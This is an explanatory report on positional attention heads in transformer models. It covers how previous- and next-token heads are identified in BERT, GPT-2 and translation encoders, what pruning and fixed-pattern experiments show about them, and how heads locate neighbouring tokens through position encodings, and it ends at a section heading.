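# Attention heads that attend to the previous or next token

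## What a positional head is and how one is identified

A transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for every position in the sequence. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one position to another. At nearly every position, some heads draw most of their information from the token directly before or after it, almost regardless of what those tokens are. Researchers call these positional heads and distinguish previous-token heads from next-token heads.

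*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) described such heads in BERT, a text encoder from Google. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) found them in the encoders of translation models, where they were among the heads that mattered most for the output. Interest revived with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which studied a mechanism that language models use to continue repeated text. A previous-token head performs the first step of this mechanism.

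### How an attention head works

Interpretability researchers call the vector at each position the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes an attention head as reading from the residual streams of several positions and writing to the residual stream of one.

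To do this, the head multiplies the vector at each position $i$ by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then compares the query of the current position with the key of every position $j$ it can reach. The result is the attention score

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where $d_k$ is the number of components in a key. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1 for each current position, and the head adds up the values in proportion to those weights:

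$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_l \exp(s_{il})} \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

A fourth matrix maps the output $o_i$ back into the residual stream at position $i$. The exponential turns a modest lead in score into a large lead in weight. In a 128-token text where every other score is zero, the previous token needs a score of about 4.8 to get half the weight and about 7.0 to get nine tenths.

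A head's queries and keys determine which tokens it attends to, and its value and output matrices determine what information it passes on from them. Because these are separate sets of parameters, knowing which token a head attends to is not enough to know what it does with that token's information.

The offset is the attended position minus the current position, so it is −1 for the previous token and +1 for the next. In a square grid of attention weights, with a row for each current position and a column for each attended position, all the weights for one offset lie on a single diagonal. A perfect previous-token head has ones along the diagonal just below the main diagonal.

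The stripe can also lie above the main diagonal, but only in models that let a token attend to later ones. BERT is trained to predict hidden tokens from the text on both sides, so its heads can attend to offset +1. Decoder language models such as GPT-2 are trained to predict each token from the ones before it. A head that could attend to the next token would copy the answer, so a causal mask prevents this. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, write the mask as a matrix that adds minus infinity to every score with $j > i$. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so every later position gets a weight of exactly zero. Next-token heads therefore exist in BERT and in translation encoders but not in GPT-2 or its successors.

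### The count in BERT

Clark and colleagues examined BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. They ran it on 1,000 random segments of Wikipedia, each with at most 128 tokens from two consecutive paragraphs, and recorded every head's attention weights. Then they computed the average weight each head gives to the current, previous and next tokens.

Most heads put little attention on the current token. Four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, on average put more than 50% of their attention on the previous token. Five others, two in layer 2 and one each in layers 1, 3 and 6, put more than 50% on the next token. Attention spread evenly over 128 tokens would put less than 1% on each. Nine of the 144 heads are therefore positional, and seven of those are in the first half of the network.

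Conventions for numbering heads differ. Clark and colleagues count layers and heads from 1 and write "4-10" for the tenth head of the fourth layer. Work on GPT-2 usually counts from 0, so L4H11 (also written 4.11) is the twelfth head of the fifth layer. This report keeps the numbering used in the work that reported each head.

The 50% threshold is a convention, and it is harder to reach in BERT because over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator token that marks the end of each paragraph. Clark and colleagues suspect that heads attend to this token when their usual function does not apply. If so, a head could attend to the previous token whenever its function does apply and still average well under 50%.

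### Three criteria that disagree

Voita and colleagues used a different test. They call a head positional if its largest weight falls on the same offset at least 90% of the time, however large that weight is. In practice, the offset was −1 or +1.

The loosest criterion in use averages the weights along each diagonal of the grid and counts a head as a previous-token head if the diagonal for offset −1 has the highest average. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that also has 144 heads, 69 heads meet this criterion. So many qualify because the average for offset −1 only has to be higher than the other averages. A head that gives 90% of its weight to the first token of the text puts just one large weight on each diagonal, which barely raises the average of the long ones, so the head can qualify with only a few percent of its weight on the previous token.

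A head can pass one criterion and fail another, as two invented examples show. The first head always gives the previous token a weight of 0.45 and spreads the remaining 0.55 thinly over a hundred others. Its largest weight is always on the previous token, so it passes Voita's rule, but its mean weight there is 0.45, so it fails Clark's test. The second head gives the previous token a weight of 1.0 on 60% of tokens and attends entirely to some other word on the rest. Its mean weight on the previous token is 0.60, so it passes Clark's test, but its largest weight is on the previous token only 60% of the time, far short of the 90% that Voita's rule requires. Both heads pass the diagonal criterion.

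It isn't obvious which of the two heads better fits the name. The steady head always attends to the previous token, but more than half of its output comes from other positions. The intermittent head attends to the previous token only some of the time, evidently depending on the text, but when it does, its output comes almost entirely from that token.

The disagreement is often smaller for real heads. In the translation models of Voita and colleagues, every positional head had an average largest weight above 0.8, so none resembled the steady head. If a head's mean weight on the previous token is $m$, that weight exceeds one half at a share of at least $2m - 1$ of positions, and any weight above one half is the largest. A mean of 0.95 therefore guarantees that the head passes the 90% rule, while a mean of 0.55 guarantees only that the previous token gets the largest weight at 10% or more of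 positions.

The thresholds also vary. *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019) uses a rule much like Voita's, but with a threshold of 0.8, and reports six heads that focus on neighboring tokens.

Work from 2026 has mostly generalized these definitions. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) extends the mean-weight test to any distance. A head is "slash-dominant" if its average weight on the token $\Delta$ positions back exceeds a threshold $\kappa$. A previous-token head is the case where $\Delta = 1$, ideally with $\kappa$ close to 1. The paper identifies slash-dominant heads in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with prominent distances of 0, 1 and 2. *WavePrune* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which a head's weight at distance $\Delta$ must be at least $1 - \epsilon$ on at least a share $1 - \eta$ of the positions that have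 a token that far back. With $\epsilon$ and $\eta$ both set to 0.1, the steady head and the intermittent head both fail.

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, instead divides the weight on the previous token by a baseline for the other positions, and requires a ratio of at least 100 for a previous-token circuit. The baseline in the printed formula is an even share of the context, which caps the ratio at 255 for 256 tokens, yet Xu reports 27,776 for one head in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2-type model. Xu probably used the head's measured weight on unrelated positions as the baseline, in which case 27,776 corresponds to a weight of roughly 0.99 on the previous token. The reported ratios are best read as a ranking of heads.

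Xu's labels came from a single query position, the last one in the sequence, so they didn't show whether a head behaves the same way elsewhere. To test this, Xu repeated the classification at five positions between 50 and 255. Seven of the nine heads with the previous-token label kept it at all five. Most of the unstable labels in the study came from confusion between attending to the previous token and attending to the current one.

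### A matter of degree

Yamagiwa and colleagues measured the mean weight that each head in GPT-2 small gives to the previous token, using 128 sequences of random tokens. L4H11, which relies on position signals that earlier layers left in the residual stream, scored highest at 0.988. By the arithmetic above, it must give the previous token more than half its weight on at least 97% of positions, so it passes all three criteria. The next heads were L3H7 at 0.533, L6H8 at 0.490 and L2H2 at 0.485, and scores then fell gradually to 0.330 for the tenth head.

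So two heads exceed Clark's 50% threshold, while 69 meet the diagonal criterion. The 69 come from a different set of prompts, but this could hardly explain so wide a gap. Yamagiwa and colleagues label the top ten as previous-token heads, though most of them would fall below the threshold Clark applied to BERT. L4H11 scores well above every other head, and the scores below it have no natural cutoff.

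The order of the heads below first place varies between measurements. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) computed the same average on random tokens in GPT-2 small and ranked L4H11 and L2H2 highest, but L2H2 came fourth in the 2026 measurement. The 2022 study sampled tokens from the whole vocabulary, while the 2026 measurement sampled only from about the first 20,000 entries. That difference may be enough to reorder heads with similar scores.

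Heads are thus positional to varying degrees, so a count of positional heads means little without the criterion, the threshold and the text used to measure them. The strongest cases, such as L4H11, are positional by any reasonable standard, but whether an intermediate head counts as positional depends on the definition.

### Adjacency that looks like syntax

Telling a positional head from one that tracks grammar is harder than choosing a threshold. Grammatically related words in English are often next to each other, so the two kinds of head can produce nearly the same attention weights.

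Clark and colleagues tested BERT's heads for syntax by treating each head as a classifier. For a given word, they took the other word that receives the most weight as the head's prediction of the given word's grammatical partner. They scored these predictions against parsed sentences from the Wall Street Journal and compared them with a baseline that always picks the word at one fixed offset, using the best offset for each relation.

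For noun compounds (as in "stock market", where "stock" modifies "market"), the best head was 4-10, with 70.4% accuracy. Always guessing the next word gives 70.2%, so this result doesn't show whether the head responds to compounds or just to the next word. Head 8-11 links determiners like "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy. The next-word guess fails whenever an adjective comes between the two and is right only 51.7% of the time, so a head that followed position alone could not match head 8-11.

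The same head can look positional on one relation and syntactic on another. Head 4-10 scores about the same as the baseline on noun compounds, but it also links passive auxiliaries to their verbs ("was" to "expected" in "was widely expected"). It reaches 82.5% on that relation, compared with 40.5% for guessing the next word, so it must be responding to something besides adjacency, which its noun-compound score alone would not have shown. It is not one of the five next-token heads counted above, none of which is in layer 4.

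Voita and colleagues call a head syntactic only if its accuracy on a relation is at least 10% higher than the accuracy of always choosing the most frequent offset. In their English–Russian model trained on news-translation data, the best head for getting from a noun to its adjective scored 74, too close to the baseline of 72 to qualify. The best head for getting from a verb to its object qualified, with a score of 78 against a baseline of 41.

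These baselines guard against mistaking a positional head for a syntactic one. Testing on random tokens guards against the opposite mistake. A random string has no compounds or determiners, so a head that still attends to the previous token can only be using order. The score of 0.988 for L4H11 in GPT-2 small was measured on random tokens, so it cannot be a by-product of English grammar. Clark's counts come from Wikipedia text and lack this protection, although it would be surprising if grammar alone could push a head's average above one half over all tokens.

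Subword joiner heads can also be mistaken for previous-token heads. Ferrando and colleagues describe them as heads that attend only to earlier pieces of the word that the current token belongs to. When a word is split into two tokens, both kinds of head attend from the second token to the first. At the first token of the next word, a previous-token head still attends to the token before it, but a subword joiner head has no earlier piece of the word to attend to.

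### Position as the rule, content as the cargo

Even a head that passes all of these tests outputs more than positional information. Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019) give a small example in *EXBERT*, their paper on a tool for exploring BERT's internals. They took the output of head 2-0 at the word "of" in the sentence "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city" and searched an annotated copy of *The Wizard of Oz* for the 50 places where the head's output was most similar. (They count from 0, so this is the first head of the third layer, where Clark and colleagues also report a next-token head.)

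In all 50 matches, the head's largest attention weight was on the following word, so by this test its choice of target is purely positional. The matches were also grammatically similar. The current word tended to be a preposition, like "of", and the following word tended to be a possessive, such as "her" or "its". Similar outputs came from similar following words, so the output must contain information about the following word.

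This example is one word in one sentence and doesn't measure how much content gets through, but it fits the formula. The attention weights fix the source at offset +1, and the value matrix passes on part of the vector there. By the third layer, that vector already includes some of its context, which is probably how the preposition could leave a trace in an output drawn mainly from the word after it.

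## What pruning and fixed patterns show in translation encoders

A head's attention weights don't show whether the model needs that head. To find out, machine translation researchers removed heads from trained models in 2019, and in 2020 they trained models whose heads followed a fixed rule about where to attend.

A translation transformer has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation one token at a time. Source tokens exchange information through the encoder's self-attention. The decoder also has self-attention, and cross-attention carries information from the encoder to the decoder. Voita and colleagues used an encoder with 48 heads, 8 in each of 6 layers. They trained models to translate English into Russian, German and French, each on 2.5 million sentence pairs from WMT, an annual translation competition. They trained another English–Russian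 model on 6 million pairs from OpenSubtitles, a collection of film and television subtitles.

Translation researchers usually measure quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100. It depends on how many of the one- to four-word sequences in a machine translation also occur in a human reference translation, with a penalty for translations that are too short. Scores can be compared only on the same test set, and differences of a few tenths of a point are often noise.

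### Ranking heads by relevance

To find the heads that contribute most, Voita and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a prediction among the parts of the network that produced it. The calculation starts from the score of the model's top choice for the next token and works backward. It splits the relevance $r_v$ of each neuron $v$ among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their inputs:

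$$r_u = \sum_v \frac{W_{uv}\,u}{\sum_{u'} W_{u'v}\,u'}\; r_v$$

Here $u$ and $u'$ are the neurons' values and $W_{uv}$ is the weight of the connection from $u$ to $v$. If a neuron with relevance 1 receives 3 from one input and 1 from another, the inputs get relevance 0.75 and 0.25. A head's relevance is the summed relevance of its output neurons, normalized within its layer and averaged over the tokens that the model generates for a set of evaluation sentences. The scores are therefore comparable only between heads in the same layer. They are also approximate because the calculation ignores nonlinear activation functions.

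In each layer, a few heads scored far above the rest. Many of them were positional heads, which also had some of the highest "confidence" values. Voita and colleagues define confidence as the average of a head's largest attention weight, excluding the end-of-sentence token. Several syntactic heads also ranked high.

The clear exception to the link between confidence and relevance was a head in the first layer that attends to rare words. Every model had one, and it was by far the most relevant head in its layer despite its low confidence. Among sentences whose rarest token was not one of the 500 most common, the head in the subtitle model pointed to that token 66% of the time.

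### Pruning with gates

Relevance describes how much a head contributes to the output, but other heads might supply the same information if that head were removed. Voita and colleagues therefore pruned the encoder. They multiplied the output of each head $h$ by a gate $g_h$, a single number that doesn't depend on the sentence. A gate of 0 removes the head and a gate of 1 leaves it unchanged.

The natural way to encourage removal is to penalize the number of nonzero gates, called the $L_0$ norm, but this count has no useful gradient for training to follow. It stays the same when a gate moves from 0.8 to 0.7 and drops only when the gate reaches exactly zero. Trying every subset of heads is also impractical, since 48 heads have about 281 trillion subsets.

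Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) solved this in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization* by making each gate random and penalizing the probability that it is open. To sample a gate, they draw a random number between 0 and 1 from a distribution with a learned parameter, stretch its range slightly (to between −0.1 and 1.1, for example), and set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. The gate can then be exactly zero, but the probability of a zero still changes smoothly with the learned parameter. In one of their examples, the gate is exactly zero about 23% of the time.

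Louizos and colleagues pruned individual weights and neurons, and Voita and colleagues applied the method to whole heads. Their training objective is

$$L(\theta, \phi) = L_{\text{xent}}(\theta, \phi) + \lambda \sum_h \bigl(1 - P(g_h = 0 \mid \phi_h)\bigr)$$

where $\theta$ are the model's ordinary parameters, $\phi$ are the parameters of the gates and $L_{\text{xent}}$ is the usual translation loss. The sum is the expected number of open gates, and a larger $\lambda$ closes more of them. In practice, almost every gate ended up either fully open or fully closed.

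To prune heads, Voita and colleagues started with a fully trained model and continued training the encoder and the gates. They froze the decoder so that it could not compensate for the pruned heads.

On the English–Russian WMT data, an encoder pruned to 10 of its 48 heads stayed within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. On the subtitle data, where sentences average 8 tokens rather than 24, an encoder pruned to 4 heads lost 0.25 BLEU. The encoder has six layers, so at least two of them had no attention heads left.

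Voita and colleagues also tracked the roles of the surviving heads in the subtitle model. With 17 heads left, the model still had heads in all three roles (positional, syntactic and rare-word). With fewer heads, the roles began to merge, and some positional heads also tracked syntactic relations. The 90% rule allows this, because a positional head can attend elsewhere on up to a tenth of tokens, and those could include many of the verbs.

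### From "pruned last" to "important"

Voita and colleagues found that the specialized heads were pruned last and concluded that these heads matter most. The penalty is the same for every head, so a head is kept if closing its gate would increase the translation loss by more than it would reduce the penalty. But the encoder keeps training during pruning, so whether a head is kept depends on how hard it is to replace once the other heads have adapted. This can differ from how much the original model relied on it.

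Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, switched off one head at a time in a trained English–French model, without retraining it. Removing a head changed BLEU significantly for only 8 of the 96 encoder heads, and for four of those BLEU rose. The largest drop was 0.53, from a base of 36.05. When they removed 80% of the encoder's self-attention heads together, BLEU fell by about 6 points, to around 30. Voita and colleagues, who retrained their model, kept a similar share of heads and lost only 0.15. The two studies used different models, languages and ways of choosing heads, but retraining probably explains much of the gap.

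The weak effect of removing single heads is consistent with the pruning result. If two heads both attend to the previous token, the model can lose either one with little harm, though losing both might do much more. A penalty on open gates would tend to close one of the two, and which one survives could be a matter of chance. The survival of a previous-token head is therefore evidence that the encoder needs the function, but much weaker evidence that it needs that particular head.

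Experiments on BERT show that chance can strongly affect which heads survive pruning. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, fine-tuned BERT on nine language-understanding tasks and pruned it as far as they could while keeping 90% of its performance. They repeated this with five random initializations of the final, task-specific layer. Agreement about which heads survived was low, between 0.15 and 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most heads had similarly low importance scores, so pruning could have removed any of them with about equal success. Their pruning method differs from the gates Voita and colleagues used, so the result doesn't apply directly to that work, but it is a reason for caution about the roles Voita and colleagues traced in one language pair and one kind of text.

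*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analyzes a simplified attention layer that has to find one informative token among noise. Because softmax weights must sum to 1, a redundant head can't switch off and adds noise to the output. This might be why removing a head sometimes improves translation, but the model has no word order, so it can't describe positional heads.

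The small losses in BLEU have also proved hard to reproduce. Behnke and Heafield, in *Losing Heads in the Lottery*, ran the code of Voita and colleagues on English–German, pruning all three kinds of attention. They lost 0.3 BLEU with 22% of heads removed, 2.0 with 53% and 4.3 with 67%, and changing the learning rate didn't help. In the corresponding English–Russian experiment, Voita and colleagues removed about 60% of heads and lost 0.24 BLEU. How many heads can be pruned from an encoder therefore seems to depend heavily on the data and training setup.

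Relevance scores computed on the unpruned model also rank positional heads highly, which strengthens the evidence from pruning that these heads are important. Neither method shows whether the encoder has to learn them.

### Replacing learned heads with fixed patterns

In *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020) tested this by fixing the attention weights of seven of the eight heads in every encoder layer before training. Three of these heads give a weight of 1.0 to the current, previous and next token, respectively. Two cover the wider context, one from two tokens back leftward and the other from two tokens ahead rightward. The last two spread their weight over the whole sentence, one favoring its end and the other its start.

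In the left-context pattern, the weight on position $j$ (counting from 0) is proportional to $(j+1)^3$. For the sixth token of a sentence, the pattern covers four positions, with weights of 0.01, 0.08, 0.27 and 0.64, so it too is mostly local in short contexts. The eighth head in each layer learned its attention as usual.

For comparison, Raganato and colleagues trained models with either eight learned heads or one in each encoder layer. All the models below have six encoder layers and six decoder layers.

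| Sentence pairs | Direction | Eight learned | Seven fixed, one learned | One learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | Korean→English | 6.67 | 8.43 | 6.14 |
| 133,000 | English→Vietnamese | 29.85 | 31.05 | 28.67 |
| 133,000 | Vietnamese→English | 26.15 | 29.16 | 25.03 |
| 159,000 | German→English | 30.86 | 32.95 | 30.22 |
| 2.9 million | English→German | 25.02 | 24.63 | 23.87 |
| 2.9 million | German→English | 30.99 | 30.61 | 30.17 |
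| 11.5 million | English→German | 26.75 | 26.52 | 26.26 |
| 11.5 million | German→English | 34.10 | 33.50 | 32.91 |

With little data, the fixed patterns improved BLEU by 1.2 to 3.0 points. With millions of sentence pairs, they lowered it by 0.2 to 0.6, and the losses of about 0.4 at 2.9 million pairs were not statistically significant. Having fewer heads to train can't explain the gains by itself, since the models with one learned head and no fixed patterns did worse than the standard model in every comparison. The remaining learned head was also dispensable, since fixing it on the last token of the sentence changed BLEU by at most 0.4 in the four translation directions tested.

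Raganato and colleagues disabled one attention pattern at a time across all encoder layers of the trained models. In the German and Vietnamese models with six decoder layers, disabling the previous-token pattern lowered BLEU by 2.7 to 3.3, and disabling the next-token pattern lowered it by 1.4 to 2.2. The drop was 1.4 to 3.1 for the left-context pattern and at most 0.9 for the right-context pattern. Removing the current-token, sentence-start or sentence-end pattern changed BLEU by at most 0.3. Disabling the learned head lowered BLEU by at most 0.8, but it also lowered accuracy in choosing the right translation for ambiguous German words, from 83.4% to 81.6% on one test.

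These models could not adapt to the missing pattern, so the losses may overstate how much an encoder needs it. In *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, You, Sun and Iyyer (2020) avoided this problem by training a new model for each arrangement of fixed heads. On a small English–German dataset, their best encoder had heads centered on the previous and next tokens in every layer and scored 30.3. A model whose heads in the lowest and highest encoder layers were all centered on the previous token scored 28.1. Heads centered on the next token therefore provide information that additional previous-token heads don't, even when the model can adapt.

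You and colleagues went further than Raganato and colleagues by fixing all self-attention in both the encoder and the decoder, leaving only cross-attention learned. Each fixed head's weights follow a bell curve centered on the previous, current or next token. The center token gets 0.40 and the tokens on either side get 0.24 each.

Across eight combinations of dataset and direction, BLEU changed by between +0.4 and −1.2. The largest loss was on English–French, the largest dataset. A stricter version, in which each head copies from a single token, lowered BLEU by a further 0.5 on English–German and 1.0 on English–Romanian.

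### Needed but not necessarily learned

You et al. also trained an English–Romanian model with no self-attention, so its encoder processed each source token in isolation. It scored 27.0, compared with 33.0 for the standard model and 32.9 for the model with fixed self-attention. Exchanging information between tokens adds about 6 points on this task, and fixed local patterns provide nearly all of that gain.

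Positional heads can be among the last to be pruned because the encoder needs information from neighboring tokens, and removing the heads that supply it hurts performance. A rule can still replace their queries and keys because each head's attention weights are nearly the same for every sentence. Both fixed-pattern studies keep the value and output matrices learned, so the model still learns what information to take from the neighboring token.

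It also fits the large gains on small datasets, which Raganato and colleagues had expected because a model may struggle to learn even simple attention patterns from few examples. Models with few heads may have the same difficulty. Voita and colleagues suggest that heads are less likely to learn important roles when a model has few of them from the start. The models they trained from scratch with the same number of heads per layer as their pruned models scored up to 0.5 BLEU lower than the pruned ones.

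Fixed positional patterns work poorly for cross-attention. When You and colleagues used them there too, BLEU fell by roughly 5 to 10 points compared with the standard model. The source word that matters for the next word of the translation depends on the sentence, so a fixed offset can't capture it.

Fixed self-attention also has drawbacks that BLEU scores mostly don't reflect. On a test of German subject-verb agreement, You and colleagues' model scored 85.8%, compared with 87.5% for the standard model, and the gap grew with the distance between the two words. Other parts of the network also seem to compensate for the fixed heads. In a four-layer English–Romanian model, removing the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, lowered BLEU by 3.2 points when self-attention was fixed but only 1.8 when it was learned. A fixed pattern might therefore work less well if it replaced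 a learned positional head in an already trained model, particularly a head that had also begun to track syntax.

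## How a head locates the neighbouring token

The fixed patterns in the translation experiments set attention weights by rule. A learned head has to produce them through its scores, so the neighboring token must score well above all the others, whatever the words are. Suppose a head can attend to $n$ positions and all but one have the same score. To give the remaining position a weight of $p$, the head must score it higher by

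$$g = \ln\frac{p\,(n-1)}{1-p}$$

This formula gives the earlier figure of about 7.0 for nine tenths of the weight in a 128-token text. With 8,192 tokens the gap is about 11.2, since each doubling of the length adds only 0.7. Giving this lead to the right token is harder, because the target changes with every position.

### Stepping back by rotation

Attention ignores word order unless something in the vectors or the scores depends on position. The original transformer added a position vector to each token's vector, built from sines and cosines at many frequencies. For one frequency $\theta$, position $i$ gets the pair

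$$p_i = (\cos\theta i,\ \sin\theta i)$$

As $i$ increases, this point moves around a circle by $\theta$ radians per token. Rotating $p_i$ backward by $\theta$ gives $p_{i-1}$, and the same rotation works at every position. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) relies on this property to describe models that use only relative positions.

A head can therefore find the previous token with one fixed pair of matrices. The query matrix rotates every pair backward by its own frequency, and the key matrix leaves the pairs as they are. The positional part of the score is then

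$$s_{ij} = \sum_k A_k \cos\bigl(\theta_k (i-1-j)\bigr)$$

where $A_k$ is positive and sets how strongly the head uses frequency $k$. Every cosine reaches its maximum at $j = i-1$, and larger matrices widen the gap.

BERT and GPT-2 instead learn a separate vector for each position. GPT-2 small has 1,024 of these vectors, each with 768 components, but three dimensions capture about 90% of their variance. In those dimensions the vectors form a helix, so a rotation combined with a small shift moves most of them close to the vector for the previous position. A head in GPT-2 small could therefore locate the previous token by nearly the same method.

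*The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* describes a two-layer model in which a first-layer head finds the previous token directly from position. When the model runs on position vectors alone, this head gives nearly all its weight to the previous token. The current token and the token two back have the next highest scores, which are about equal. Adding the token vectors makes the pattern less sharp. On random text, the start-of-text token then also gets a large share of the weight, and the current token and the token two back get about 0.07 each.

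### The indirect route in GPT-2 small

L4H11, the strongest previous-token head in GPT-2 small, doesn't need exact position vectors. Its attention barely changes when these vectors are averaged in groups of ten, and the model still completes a repeated phrase with over 99% confidence. The averaging gives ten consecutive tokens the same position vector, so a head that simply rotated these vectors couldn't find the previous token within a group. Performance starts to break down only with groups of 50 to 100 positions.

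The causal mask provides information about position. A head that attends evenly to every token it can reach averages over one more token at each successive position, so its output varies with position. Early-layer heads of this kind add a new position signal to the residual stream. Blocking attention to the previous token at every fifth position in the first four layers disrupts L4H11's attention pattern, even when the learned position vectors are left intact.

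A text that repeats one token 1,024 times isolates this signal, because only position can make the vectors differ. At the input to the third layer, the differences again form a helix, which lies in almost the same three dimensions as the learned helix but has a different shape.

Earlier previous-token heads such as L2H2 and L3H3 use the signal to score each nearby token higher than the one before it. The mask removes everything after the current token, so the current token would score highest, but these heads also lower the score of any token whose vector resembles the current token's. This lowers the current token's own score and leaves the previous token with the highest score. When the same token occurs twice in a row, however, the previous token resembles the current one, so its score falls too.

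In L4H11, the scores already peak at offset −1 before the mask is applied. Averaging the rebuilt position signal in groups of ten just before L2H2 badly damages that head's pattern, but doing so just before L4H11 has little effect. L4H11 therefore seems to combine the outputs of at least six earlier previous-token heads. For example, if those heads have copied information about token $i-1$ to position $i$, L4H11 could attend to the token that matches it. L4H11 also has trouble with doubled tokens, which is consistent with a matching mechanism. The evidence is mostly attention plots on individual prompts, so it identifies the main route but doesn't measure how much each signal contributes.

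This route takes several layers. *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) proved that a single head with no position encoding cannot reliably attend to the previous token. The counterexample is a start token followed by two copies of another token. The copies have identical keys, so they get equal scores and neither can receive more than half the weight. The proof covers a head in isolation, so it doesn't rule out a series of heads like the one in GPT-2.

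### Separating left from right

L2H2's method would fail in an encoder, where scores that rise toward later tokens would keep rising past the current one. A score that depends only on a token's distance, not its direction, would also fail, because offsets −1 and +1 would tie and neither could get more than half the weight. Such a score can work in a decoder, because the mask removes offset +1.

Comparing raw position vectors gives a score that doesn't depend on which token comes first, since $p_i \cdot p_j = p_j \cdot p_i$. The query and key matrices can make the score depend on order if their product is not symmetric, as when it rotates position vectors back by one token. For a frequency of $\theta$ radians per token, the cosine after this rotation is 1 at offset −1 and $\cos 2\theta$ at offset +1. The latter is −0.42 when $\theta = 1$ but 0.9998 when $\theta = 0.01$, so high frequencies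 distinguish the previous token from the next one well and low frequencies barely do. Rotating forward instead gives a next-token head.

The best evidence on how BERT-type models distinguish the previous token from the next comes from ALBERT, a compact variant of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer. In *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Wennberg and Henter (2021) replaced every word vector with the average over the vocabulary, so that only position could affect the scores. Some heads then favored the previous token, others favored the next, and some showed little or no dependence on position. These patterns were nearly the same throughout the text. ALBERT's matrices therefore allow a head to score the previous and next tokens differently. BERT-base probably works similarly, but its learned position vectors are less regular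 than ALBERT's.

*The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025) reports that query-key matrices are more symmetric in encoder-only models than in decoder-only ones. Encoders could still use a few asymmetric heads to tell left from right. The paper compares medians over each model's layers, and Clark and colleagues counted only nine positional heads in BERT-base, so a few such heads would hardly affect the result.

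### RoPE and the need for fast frequencies

Gemma, Llama and Qwen models use rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which adds no position vector to the residual stream. It splits each query and key into pairs of components and rotates pair $k$ at position $i$ by the angle $i\theta_k$. The rotations partly cancel in the dot product, so position affects the score only through the distance $\Delta = i - j$. Leaving out the constant scaling,

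$$s(\Delta) = \sum_k A_k\cos(\theta_k\Delta + \varphi_k) = \sum_k \bigl(a_k\cos\theta_k\Delta + b_k\sin\theta_k\Delta\bigr)$$

Here $A_k$ is the product of the lengths of the query and key pairs, and $\varphi_k$ is the angle between them before rotation. The cosine terms are the same for offsets $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$, while the sine terms change sign. Setting $\varphi_k = -\theta_k$ turns each term into $A_k\cos(\theta_k(\Delta-1))$, which peaks at the previous token. Barbero and colleagues proved that this construction can bring the attention weight on the previous token arbitrarily close to 1 if the queries and keys are long enough.

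In practice, a head needs several fast frequencies whose cosines all peak at distance 1 but not together at other distances. At 1 radian per token, the cosine is 1.00 at distance 1 and 0.54 at distances 0 and 2, but it rises back to 0.96 at distance 7, after almost a full turn. The next frequency in a standard head with 128 components, 0.866, gives only 0.46 at distance 7. At distance 45 these two frequencies give 0.9998 and 0.92, but the third, 0.750, gives −0.01. Slow frequencies contribute little because their cosines barely change between neighbouring tokens. At 0.01 radians per token, the drop between distances 1 and 2 is only 0.00005.

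The peak stays in place for all tokens only if $A_k$ and $\varphi_k$ hardly depend on the words, so the head's queries and keys must each be nearly the same at every position. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* found roughly this in heads that favor a fixed distance between 0 and 4. On average, a single direction accounts for over 90% of the squared length of the queries, the keys or both. In the first layer of Gemma-7B and Llama3-8B-Instruct, token vectors share a component, which the heads' matrices pick out. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct adds large constant vectors to queries and keys, which has the same effect.

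The same work tested frequencies by leaving about a tenth of them unrotated. Attention weight at the favored distance fell most when the unrotated frequencies came from the fastest third and least when they came from the slowest third. Heads needed a mean weight of only 0.1 to be included, so these results cover many heads much weaker than L4H11.

Barbero and colleagues found strong positional heads in Gemma 7B that rely mostly on the highest frequencies, although the model as a whole uses the lowest ones most. Head 8 of the first layer is a previous-token head. For seven tokens of one prompt, it scored the previous token 11 to 30 higher than the current one. The researchers consider its mechanism strikingly similar to their construction, but the scores reached only 18% to 45% of what perfectly aligned queries and keys of the same length would give. In a head that attends to the current token,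 the figure was roughly 70% to 80%.

Gemma 7B also has an intermittent positional head, which attends to the previous token only if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start of the text. High frequencies restrict the head to the previous position. A very low frequency makes the start token the default by raising its score and lowering the scores of the others.

### Testing position by moving tokens

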